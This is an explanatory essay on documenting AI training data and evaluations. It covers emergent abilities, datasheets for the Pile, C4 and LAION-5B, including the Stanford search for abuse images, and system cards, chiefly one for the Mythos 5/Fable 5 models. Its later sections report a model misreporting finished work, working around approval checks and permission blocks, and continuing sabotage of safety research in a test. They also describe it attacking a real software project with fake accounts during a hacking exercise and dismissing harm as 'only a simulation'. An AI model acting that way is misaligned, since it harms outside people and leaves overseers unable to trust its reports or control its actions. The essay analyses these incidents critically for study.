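Developers often test small versions of a model to predict what a large one will do. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities can't be predicted this way. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply.

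Another of their examples is the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. PaLM, a larger model with a broadly similar design, later succeeded. Similarly, prompting models to work through maths word problems step by step beat ordinary prompting only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters, so a developer who had tried it on a small model would have concluded that it was useless.

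*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argues instead that the jumps come from how researchers score models. Suppose a model adding numbers gets each digit of a five-digit answer right independently with probability p. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵, so as p rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. A test that gives no credit for partly correct answers will show almost no progress and then a sudden jump. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and his co-authors gave credit for individual digits, the models' progress at addition looked gradual and predictable.

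Wei and colleagues had themselves found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models were already assigning higher probability to the right answers while their test scores stayed flat. They did not think this settled the matter, because scores also jump on classification tasks, where no answer can be partly correct. But multiple-choice scoring is still all or nothing, so a model could gradually assign more probability to the right option without any change in its score.

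*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested that possibility on two multiple-choice exams. The researchers replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave the correct option, and with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's predicted probabilities and the truth. Both measures can change gradually, but performance still improved abruptly once the model's training loss, its average error at predicting text, fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, which seems right on this evidence.

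If Wei and colleagues are right about an ability, a developer writing a card at release cannot rely on results from smaller models and has to test the finished one. A card's record that a model cannot do something is also weak evidence that its successor will be unable to do it. A threshold in training loss does not help much with forecasting, because researchers can find it only after some model has crossed it.

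If Schaeffer and his co-authors are right, developers can give better warning by publishing finer measurements. A reader who sees only "3% on five-digit sums" may conclude that the model cannot add, but one who also learns that it gets half the digits right can expect the next version to do much better. Users may still experience the change as sudden, because a bookkeeper has no use for a total with four correct digits out of five. Steady progress on each digit can therefore make a useless tool useful within a single release.

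Finer measurements can only be made on a task that someone has chosen to measure, and the two sides' disagreement makes little difference to this limit. Wei and colleagues wrote that "we likely do not know the full scope" of the tasks that language models can perform from a few examples. OpenAI could not have learned from a smooth curve for addition in 2020 that it should try asking GPT-3 to think step by step.

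## Datasheets for web-scale training data: the Pile and LAION-5B

Developers train general-purpose models on text and images that nobody has looked through. The Pile, an open collection of mostly English text, contains 211 million documents. At a minute each, reading them would take one person about 1,760 years of full-time work, and more than 240,000 of them are whole books, which take far longer than a minute. To fill in a datasheet, the makers of such a collection still have to say what is in it, whether any of it is offensive and whether it identifies anyone.

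### The case for collecting less

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru et al.) proposes that developers prevent documentation debt by collecting no more data than they have budgeted to document. It argues that a large web collection is not a fair sample of people or opinions. For example, OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men. Developers then filter the text, often without measuring what else they remove. To understand why a trained model is biased, they need to know what was in its data. Tests on the finished model are a poor substitute, because testers must decide in advance which groups to test for. Many tests also rely on automatic toxicity scorers, which have their own biases.

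How restrictive this rule is depends on how thorough the documentation must be. A few volunteers can follow it if describing each source is enough, because the Pile's 211 million documents come from only 22 sources. But if someone has to examine every document, only an organisation that could pay thousands of readers could build anything like the Pile.

### What the Pile's makers could answer

EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released the Pile on 1 January 2021. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) followed a year later, after developers had trained GPT-J, Jurassic-1 and other language models on the data. Gebru and colleagues had intended datasheet questions to influence what dataset creators collect, but by then EleutherAI could only describe what it had done.

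The datasheet gives the size of every component and is most informative about the material that EleutherAI collected itself.

| Component | Size | How the text was collected, according to the datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 19,021,454 code files, 95 GiB | EleutherAI scraped small repositories, kept files under 100 KB and took a sample from the 600 GiB that remained |
| Stack Exchange | 15,622,475 questions with answers, 32 GiB | EleutherAI used the site's official files and kept up to three answers with at least three upvotes |
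| FreeLaw | 3,562,015 court opinions, 51 GiB | EleutherAI downloaded them from the Free Law Project but does not know how the project got them |
| Books3 | 196,640 books, 101 GiB | In various ways, some of them undisclosed; readers should ask its creator, Shawn Presser, or its host |
| OpenSubtitles | 446,612 sets of film subtitles, 13 GiB | Unknown |

Biderman and colleagues also acknowledged that nearly all the books in Books3, which came from a private file-sharing site, were under copyright. They believed that American law allowed their use. A developer who was less confident could leave out Books3 and rebuild the Pile with EleutherAI's code.

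Their answers about content are much less useful. They answered "probably" for 20 of the 22 components when asked whether the data might offend or upset a reader. They did not know how much sensitive information the Pile contained, though they expected some, and had "no idea" how representative any component was. They explained that the collection was too large to search systematically. These answers are honest, but they gave the same "probably" for the minutes of the European Parliament and for 55 million scraped web pages, so a reader cannot tell which is more likely to contain upsetting material.

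Some of the gaps in the Pile's datasheet have nothing to do with the dataset's size. Two entries still contain the placeholder "[date]". The answer to whether individuals could be identified from the data is "Not applicable". EleutherAI could have answered that question correctly without reading all 211 million documents, because the Pile includes 517,401 emails from Enron, and EleutherAI kept the speakers' names when it cleaned the parliamentary minutes.

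### The C4 audit

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a filtered snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its makers published little about its contents. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) filled some of the gap by analysing the text and tracing its sources. The researchers found a significant amount of text from patents and US military websites, as well as machine-generated text, such as automatic translations, and examples from benchmarks used to test language models.

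Those benchmark examples can also affect the scores in model cards. A model trained on a test's questions may score well because it memorized the answers, so a reader needs to know about the training data to interpret the score.

The audit also covered the pages excluded from C4. The dataset's creators had removed every page containing any word on a blocklist of about 400, most of them related to sex. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* had predicted that this would suppress online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people, because the list included words such as "twink". Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text from and about minorities. An ordinary datasheet would have listed the blocklist under preprocessing without describing its effect. The audit suggests that outsiders can reduce documentation debt after release if they can get the data.

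### What LAION disclosed about LAION-5B

In 2022 LAION released LAION-5B, a much larger successor to LAION-400M. LAION started from about 50 billion images in Common Crawl and kept the 5.85 billion whose captions matched well enough according to CLIP. The dataset consists of captions and links, so anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites.

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) includes a full datasheet with 59 questions. It gives the exact CLIP thresholds and names the sponsors, Hugging Face and Stability AI. It discloses that the dataset links to sexually explicit, racist and abusive material, which LAION kept so that safety researchers could study it. LAION had not notified anyone whose picture it linked to. It argued that website owners consented by not blocking Common Crawl's software, but conceded that the people in the photographs might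 not have agreed to their upload.

Schuhmann and colleagues also wrote that "under no circumstance" should anyone put models into production using the dataset as it was. But they chose the CC BY 4.0 licence, which permits commercial use, so as with CLIP, the licence allowed something discouraged in the documentation. Stability AI later trained image generators on a filtered subset.

The datasheet contains very little about illegal images. The paper says that LAION used CLIP to filter out illegal content and warns that automated filters let some harmful images through, but it does not estimate how many. None of the 59 questions is directly about illegal content. The closest is whether export controls or "other regulatory restrictions" apply to the dataset or to individual items, and the answer is "No". The datasheet should have included the more candid warning that LAION's lead engineer had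 given in a 2021 chat about child abuse images, quoted in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023): "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

Outside review did not catch the problem either. The University of Washington's ethics office told LAION that the work did not need its review, and ethics reviewers for the NeurIPS conference found no serious issues.

### How Stanford searched the dataset

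Some people suspected that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but nobody had shown it. Margaret Mitchell, who co-invented the model card and was by then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking and that "none has been found", as 404 Media reports. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, confirmed the suspicion.

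Thiel described the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. He began with the images that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe. He sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares images with fingerprints of known abuse material and can recognise slightly altered copies. PhotoDNA fetched the images, so Stanford never had to download or view them. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who are legally allowed to view such material, then checked the matches.

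This first pass could produce few matches. It found 27 in one segment of the dataset, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Thiel then searched for more using the images' CLIP embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for images with similar content. He found hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA by looking for the nearest neighbours of confirmed abuse images. He also ran a classifier designed to detect abuse images that nobody had reported before, and compared exact fingerprints in LAION's files with a list from NCMEC.

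PhotoDNA accepted about five links a second, so checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years. Stanford examined more than 32 million entries (The Register, *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset*, 2023), or about half a percent of the total. It found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them.

The true number was probably higher. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were already dead, and his "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what he had found. Dead links also make the dataset harder to document. LAION said in the datasheet that it could not archive the images or guarantee that they would stay online. Two developers who downloaded "LAION-5B" a year apart would therefore have trained on different pictures, and neither could learn from the datasheet exactly which ones.

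### Why inspecting a sample would not have helped

The 1,008 validated instances amount to about one in every 5.8 million entries. If LAION's staff had inspected 100,000 images chosen at random, they would have had less than a 2% chance of seeing even one of them, and could have reported in good faith that they had found nothing. For a 95% chance, the number of images needed, n, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the share of images that are illegal. This gives roughly 3 ÷ p, or 17 million images. If the true number of illegal images were five times higher, it would still take about 3.5 million.

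American law also makes it a crime to search for or view such images, even for someone trying to clean a dataset. Matching fingerprints avoids both difficulties. Thiel said that LAION could have removed every known abuse image while building the dataset if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. LAION instead relied on CLIP and a list of keywords, including "underaged", a legal concept that an image model is unlikely to have learned.

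The datasheet's questions are mostly about how creators gathered and processed their data, and LAION answered most of those well. Finding a rare item requires a search designed for it. A datasheet could still record which searches the creators ran, against which lists, and when. Readers would learn more from that than from a general warning about disturbing content.

### Cleaning and reissuing LAION-5B

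LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. LAION could not delete only the illegal links and publish the rest, because anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of abuse images. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes how it instead removed the illegal links together with tens of millions of others, mainly ones that its classifier had rated as probably unsafe. Holders of old copies can now delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links were illegal.

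LAION searched for the illegal links using 16.2 million fingerprints from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre, along with Thiel's own list, and 2,236 links matched. The dataset it reissued in August 2024 has about 5.5 billion pairs, and users have to state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading it.

LAION found 2,236 links that matched its partners' lists of suspected abuse material. It calls this an upper bound on the links known to its partners, since many are probably dead, and argues that this disproves claims of many thousands. That argument is too strong, because LAION matched exact fingerprints, which change completely if anyone resizes or recompresses an image. The check could have missed altered copies of known images, as well as any image that no organisation had yet recorded. Thiel's search was more tolerant of alterations but covered only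 a small part of the dataset. The announcement is still better documentation than the original datasheet on this point, because LAION gives the sources of its lists, their cut-off date of July 2024 and the number of matches, so someone with newer lists could repeat the check.

Reissuing the dataset did not change models already trained on the old version. Thiel estimated that Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone had thousands of derivatives, and he thought most of the harm came from the models. Schuhmann and colleagues had encouraged developers to state in their model cards which parts of LAION-5B they used. Where developers did so, users can at least tell which models the discovery affects.

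### Search tools and openly documented collections

LAION defends publishing such a dataset on the grounds that outsiders can then examine it. It released a search page that used embeddings to find the closest matches to words or an image, and Thiel's search used the same kind of embeddings. Similar tools exist for text, such as OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025. It finds exact phrases that a model's answer shares with its training data. A match shows where the phrase occurs in the data, but not that the model learned it there.

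Search makes it much easier to document a large collection after it has been built, but someone still has to know what to look for. A parent can look up a child's name, and a publisher can look up a book. But searching C4 would not find the pages its blocklist removed.

Newer collections also weaken the claim that scale prevents documentation. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text, about nine times as much as the Pile. It lists licences for individual datasets, even those obtained as part of a larger collection. For example, it gives each component of the DialogStudio collection its own entry, including a set of customers' questions to banks. EleutherAI had often left such detail to the original source.

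Documenting sources takes more work as the number of sources grows, but hardly any more as the number of documents from each source grows. The Common Pile's makers also followed something close to Bender and Gebru's rule. They included only text whose legal status they could account for, and they still collected eight terabytes. But a licence gives little information about what a text contains. Anyone who wants to know whether the Common Pile includes private information or benchmark questions has to search it, as Dodge and colleagues did with C4.

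### Synthetic, licensed and user data

Developers now train on much more than public web pages, and each additional kind of data is hard to document for a different reason.

Synthetic data is text or images that a model generated. To document its origin, a developer has to name the model, the prompts and any filtering, but the model's own training data may be undocumented. HH-RLHF, one entry in the Common Pile's licence table, contains conversations between paid workers and a language model. Its two licences don't identify that model's training data. Web collections also contain unlabelled synthetic text, such as the machine translations in C4.

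A developer that licenses data, such as a newspaper's archive, knows exactly who supplied it and what it covers. A datasheet would be easy to write, but the contract may forbid the developer to disclose the terms or even the existence of the deal.

A developer that trains on chatbot conversations has the text but cannot let outsiders search it without exposing the people who wrote it. Users may also ask the developer to delete their data, so the collection keeps changing. The developer can still publish what kinds of conversation it used, what period they came from, whether users could opt out, and how it removed personal details.

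### Reasons for not disclosing

Documentation of training data has gaps for both technical and legal reasons. EleutherAI did not know how old the subtitles in the Pile were, and no team can vouch for every item in a collection of billions. The law prevents LAION from publishing the 2,236 links, and a company that disclosed a component like Books3 would show copyright holders whom to sue.

The law can also discourage developers from looking for child abuse images. American online services have to report any they become aware of, but have no duty to search for them. Bryce Westlake, a criminologist who studies such material, told 404 Media that dataset creators probably ignore the issue because they have no solution, and think "it's better that people just don't know".

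EleutherAI's volunteers published the names and sizes of the Pile's 22 components without any funding, so a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model could also list its sources. When a company withholds that list, it is more likely because of competition, contracts and fear of lawsuits than because of the dataset's size. To press companies to disclose more, the European Union now requires a public summary of training content, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about data.

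The companies that disclosed the least about their training data have also faced the least scrutiny of it. OpenAI released CLIP but not the 400 million image-text pairs it trained the model on, so outsiders could not search them as Thiel searched LAION-5B. Fortune (2023) points out that Stanford scanned only LAION's dataset, and Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees.

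## System cards for frontier models: from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes their training data in less than a page, as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, other datasets and text generated by models. The document is 319 pages long, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page about it. In most of the rest, Anthropic reports tests of what the models can do, what they tend to do and how well the company's safeguards work.

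Meta proposed the system card in February 2022 and tried it on the software that ranks posts in Instagram's feed. Several models and a lot of ordinary code determine which post a user sees first, so a card for any one model would not have explained the ranking. Two months later OpenAI released a similar document for its image generator DALL-E 2, and devoted much of it to the filters on prompts and the limits on who could use the product.

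OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 compared answers from an early version with answers from the version launched after safety training. More than 50 outside experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. The Alignment Research Center tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted developers to start with a model's intended uses, but OpenAI started with the harms it feared, which it could list without knowing what its customers would do with the model.

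Later in 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each adopted a policy that defines levels of dangerous ability and the precautions required at each level. Companies now use system cards to argue that a new model is below a given level, or that the precautions are in place.

### What the 319 pages contain

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same trained model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic lifts the relevant blocks for Mythos 5 and offers it only to a few vetted partners.

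| Part of the card | Pages | What Anthropic covers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, paid workers, usage policy, new safeguards |
| Catastrophic risks | 42 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, harm from the model's own misconduct |
| Cybersecurity | 12 | Finding and exploiting software flaws; attempts to break the safeguards |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias, elections |
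| Agentic safety | 11 | Misuse of the model as an agent, and attacks that hijack it |
| Alignment | 119 | Deception, recklessness, honesty, awareness of being tested |
| Model welfare | 34 | The model's preferences and apparent wellbeing |
| Capabilities | 56 | Benchmarks for code, mathematics, office work, health, languages and other areas |
| Changelog, summary, contents and appendix | 24 | |

The card has no intended-use field. Anthropic refers readers to its Usage Policy, which lists prohibited uses and requirements for high-risk settings. A law firm therefore has to use the capabilities chapter to judge whether the model suits its needs. The chapter includes the model's result on a benchmark for legal agents, but the firm has to decide how closely that benchmark resembles its own work.

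### Testing for help with biological weapons

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. For each automated test, Anthropic set a score that it would consider notable.

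| Test | Threshold it bears on | Mark | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.77 and 0.91 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.56 |
| Designing DNA that passes a supplier's screening, for ten pathogens | CB-1 | All ten | Two |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Better than three-quarters of 57 human participants | Passed |
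| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Passed |

These marks do not determine whether a model has reached either threshold. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 although it missed two of the marks, and concluded that it had not reached CB-2 although it passed both tests. On the virology task that Mythos 5 narrowly failed, it gave shorter answers than an earlier model and skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewarded. Anthropic regards the two CB-2 tests as early indicators, which a dangerous model would pass but a harmless one might pass too. Still, a reader cannot tell what scores would have changed either conclusion.

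The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models to plan the defence of a crop against an invented plant disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and the other three were generalists. All six teams used Mythos 5 and had 16 hours. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

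Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The evidence for this is thin because there were only three teams of each kind. If both kinds were equally good, at least two generalist teams would beat all the specialist teams by luck one time in five, and this could also happen occasionally if the specialists were somewhat better. The time saved is also only the graders' estimate, because no team worked without the model.

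Other results pointed the opposite way. Five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a biological attack on paper, and scrutiny exposed critical gaps in every plan. Expert reviewers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, was too optimistic, and often carried out a request even after identifying a scientific flaw in it.

Anthropic called its conclusion on CB-2 "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models" and then took precautions that suit a borderline model. Fable 5 has new classifiers for frontier research in biology, and vetted researchers can apply for access to the full model. The discussion around the table of results justifies that decision in a way that passes and fails alone would not, and it lets outsiders disagree with particular steps.

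### Testing for automated AI research

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. The company used to rule out that a model had reached this threshold by testing it on a set of automated research tasks. Anthropic no longer relies on these tasks because Mythos 5 exceeded the top human standard on all but one.

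Anthropic relied mainly on its own staff's experience. It searched 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 of them the model stated an unchecked guess as fact, in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one of those nine, Claude found that code written by an AI agent needed two human approvals. It followed an earlier note to itself to put the user's name on such code so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check stopped it.

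An engineer can learn more from these examples than from most benchmark scores. They are weaker evidence about the threshold, because Anthropic chose them to illustrate shortcomings, and a model that makes such mistakes could still speed up research a great deal.

To measure the rate of progress, Anthropic used an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. Mythos 5 scored 161.29, compared with 158.91 for the best version of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and the margins of error overlap. Both models were above the earlier trend by a similar amount. Anthropic interpreted this as a single jump followed by a return to the earlier rate. It added that, by its internal measures, its overall pace had less than doubled, but it kept most of those measures private.

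METR, a non-profit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time and information before giving a more confident answer. In the card's summary, Anthropic says only that METR's testing was "consistent with this conclusion". The card does not describe METR's uncertainty until page 50.

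The same chapter corrects several older cards. Anthropic found that scores on one task, in which the model tries to make a small language model train faster, had varied with the processor each run used. On a fixed processor, Claude Sonnet 4.6's speedup rose from 22.33 times to 35.52 times. Its card had misprinted the 22.33 as 16.53.

### One model in several systems

System cards are supposed to describe the product as well as the model, and Fable 5 shows why this is difficult. When one of its classifiers triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release) answers instead, and the app tells the user. Developers using the API get a refusal by default, unless they have set up a fallback. Fable 5 scores close to Mythos 5 where the classifiers stay inactive and close to Opus 4.8 where they trigger. A biologist who chose Fable 5 for its life sciences scores might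 therefore get the older model's answers to the most advanced questions.

Anthropic also found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than before. It largely fixed this on claude.ai by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. A company that builds a counselling app through the API writes its own system prompt and would not get the fix automatically, so the test results without the fix are the relevant ones for that company.

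Anthropic has updated the card since publishing it. On 11 June it revised its description of a safeguard whose behaviour it had changed. On 25 June it corrected the summary's answer to one of the card's main questions, how much risk the model's own misconduct poses. For 16 days the summary had given this risk as "low" while the main text gave it as "very low".

### Contamination

Most readers will look first at the benchmark scores, which may be too high if the training data contained test answers, like the benchmark examples in C4. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions in a benchmark and has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of all the questions. It will score 64% and appear better than a rival that solves 62% without memorised answers.

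A developer can search its training data for test questions, or compare the model's score on questions found in the data with its score on the rest. Outsiders can do neither unless they have the data, as Dodge and colleagues did. A model with web access may also find the answers during a test. Anthropic's card includes an appendix with the blocklist it used for one benchmark taken with web access, Humanity's Last Exam.

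Unpublished tests avoid contamination. Dyno Therapeutics supplied the RNA and virus-shell tests and had never published their sequences, so Mythos 5 could not have memorised the answers. But readers cannot rerun unpublished tests, so a developer who wants to rule out contamination often has to give up some of the outside checking that Mitchell and colleagues hoped public test data would allow.

### What outside readers found

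*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It examines the documents and not the models, which nobody could use when it was published. A US export-control directive had barred all foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company shut them down for everyone three days after their release. By August, Fable 5 was generally available, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

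Simula's main finding is that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software, others on very large amounts of computing or on configurations that customers cannot get. The cards from OpenAI and Google had similar limitations. Anthropic gave more information than either about contamination and how its models compare with competitors', although it had dropped some details of contaminated training data that earlier cards included.

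The reviewers also thought that Anthropic made the model seem safer than the evidence showed by giving bad results little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. They found similar declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Their most striking example is a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research.

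Simula gives that figure without enough context. The testers started each task with a record in which the model already appeared to be sabotaging the research, then measured whether it continued. Anthropic argues that this artificial start makes the result less dangerous than it sounds. That is reasonable, since the test does not show that Mythos 5 would begin such sabotage. But a model that takes over a half-finished task from another agent could find itself in a similar position, and the increase over earlier models is still bad news.

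Simula objected that Anthropic had added a "covert safeguard" that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without telling users. This criticism is now partly out of date. In the 11 June version of the system card, Anthropic describes a safeguard against the development of rival frontier models that hands the request to an Opus model, with a notice in Anthropic's apps. Reviewers of system cards therefore have to record which version they read.

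A checklist can make such reviews more systematic. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and listed what readers need to interpret a test of a model's chemical or biological abilities. The developer should explain which threat the test concerns and what result would show that the danger is present or absent. It should give a sample question, the number of questions and the scoring method. It should also state the exact version of the model, which safeguards were active and how the testers elicited the model's abilities. It should report the scores with the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with human performance, or explain why there is no such comparison. The developer should also report how long it had to consider the results before release and any notable disagreement about what they meant.

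How a company runs a test can change what the score means. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one for its o3 model. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can compare the result with others only if OpenAI documents the change. Testing a model only with its safeguards on can also make it look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

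By these standards, Anthropic reported the RNA test well. It named the version, gave the model two hours, a graphics processor and a million tokens, and ran it eight times. It also explained that the 57 human participants came from the upper end of the American job market and had two to three hours each. For the older virology tests, it mostly referred readers to previous cards. The biology chapter is weakest on interpretation. Anthropic listed the evidence on both sides of the CB-2 question, but did not commit to any result that would have reversed its answer, or say whether any of its assessors disagreed.

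STREAM covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a company could follow it perfectly and still use a poor test. Under a related 2025 proposal, the audit card, evaluators would report the circumstances of their work, which matter as much as the result for METR's test of Mythos 5. These circumstances include the evaluators' computing resources, their access and who reviewed them.

### The July 2026 test

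The month after the card came out, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and ran the model without the cyber safeguards that Fable 5 has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and iTnews reports that AISI found no resulting harm.

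The testers were also at fault. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that this incident and similar ones at AI companies had different causes but shared one failure: "they weren't being monitored".

The June card contained a partial warning. Anthropic wrote in the summary that Mythos 5 sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals", and that the model's internal activity suggested it was aware of transgressing. Staff had seen it get around restrictions to finish a task. A careful reader would have expected such trouble when the model had a difficult goal and few barriers.

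That reader would not have expected anything so serious. Anthropic had found no overtly malicious actions when it monitored internal use, and in its launch announcement it described the level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. Both statements may have been accurate, because Anthropic had mostly watched the model help its own engineers, whereas AISI gave it a hacking task and an open connection. The announcement's conclusion was based on an average over Anthropic's tests, but a partner planning to use Mythos 5 for security work needed to know how it behaved when doing that work.

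The incident also complicates a worry that Anthropic had discussed at length in the card. Models increasingly notice that they may be in a test, and might behave better when they do. AISI's researchers replayed the July exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

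A model that believes it is being tested can behave worse as well as better, and its stated belief may be little more than an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. AISI has since found that a pre-release version of a later model, Mythos 5.2, often considered that it might be under evaluation, which makes its test results a weaker guide to its behaviour in real use.

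AISI has stressed that the test conditions do not reflect commercial use. Fable 5 has classifiers between its users and this behaviour, so the card's cybersecurity results with safeguards on better indicate what those users will encounter. The July test matters most to partners who use Mythos 5 itself.

### What the cards leave out, and why

Some information is missing from the June card because Anthropic and METR did not have it. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work. METR did not know how much harder tasks would have to be for Mythos 5 to fail consistently. Anthropic can also see little of how governments use its models, so it could not test them on realistic versions of that work.

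Other details would be dangerous to publish. All five teams that planned a biological attack settled on the same class of agent. Anthropic does not name it, so readers cannot judge whether the plans were plausible. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show such details to an independent body, such as AISI, and publish that body's statement in the card.

Commercial secrecy explains many of the other omissions. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. In the card itself, Anthropic cites competition as its reason for not fully disclosing how much AI speeds up its own research.

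That last omission turned out to be important. METR later spent months investigating the speed-up, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

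That reason is hard to classify as either commercial or safety-related. Information that helps a competitor is commercially valuable, but Anthropic also considers faster AI development elsewhere dangerous, and built a safeguard into Fable 5 to avoid contributing to it. Both motives would lead to the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which one decided a given case. An independent body with access to the material could at least judge whether the danger was real.

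The public and private evidence also seem to support different conclusions about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's central estimate as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase probably due to AI. He notes that the released models alone could still suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, which is how Anthropic had read its index in June. The results for unreleased models rule out that reading. Some of those models may be newer than the card, so the results do not show that Anthropic was wrong at the time. But the published figures fitted both a single jump and a sustained faster pace, and the data that could decide between them were private.

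METR reached a similarly mixed verdict on the models Anthropic had on 15 July, five weeks after the card. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had earlier noted the dependence on private evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered a report from February.

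System cards could copy the way METR's arrangement with Anthropic handled redactions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The June card has no such list, so readers learn about an omission only where Anthropic chose to mention it.

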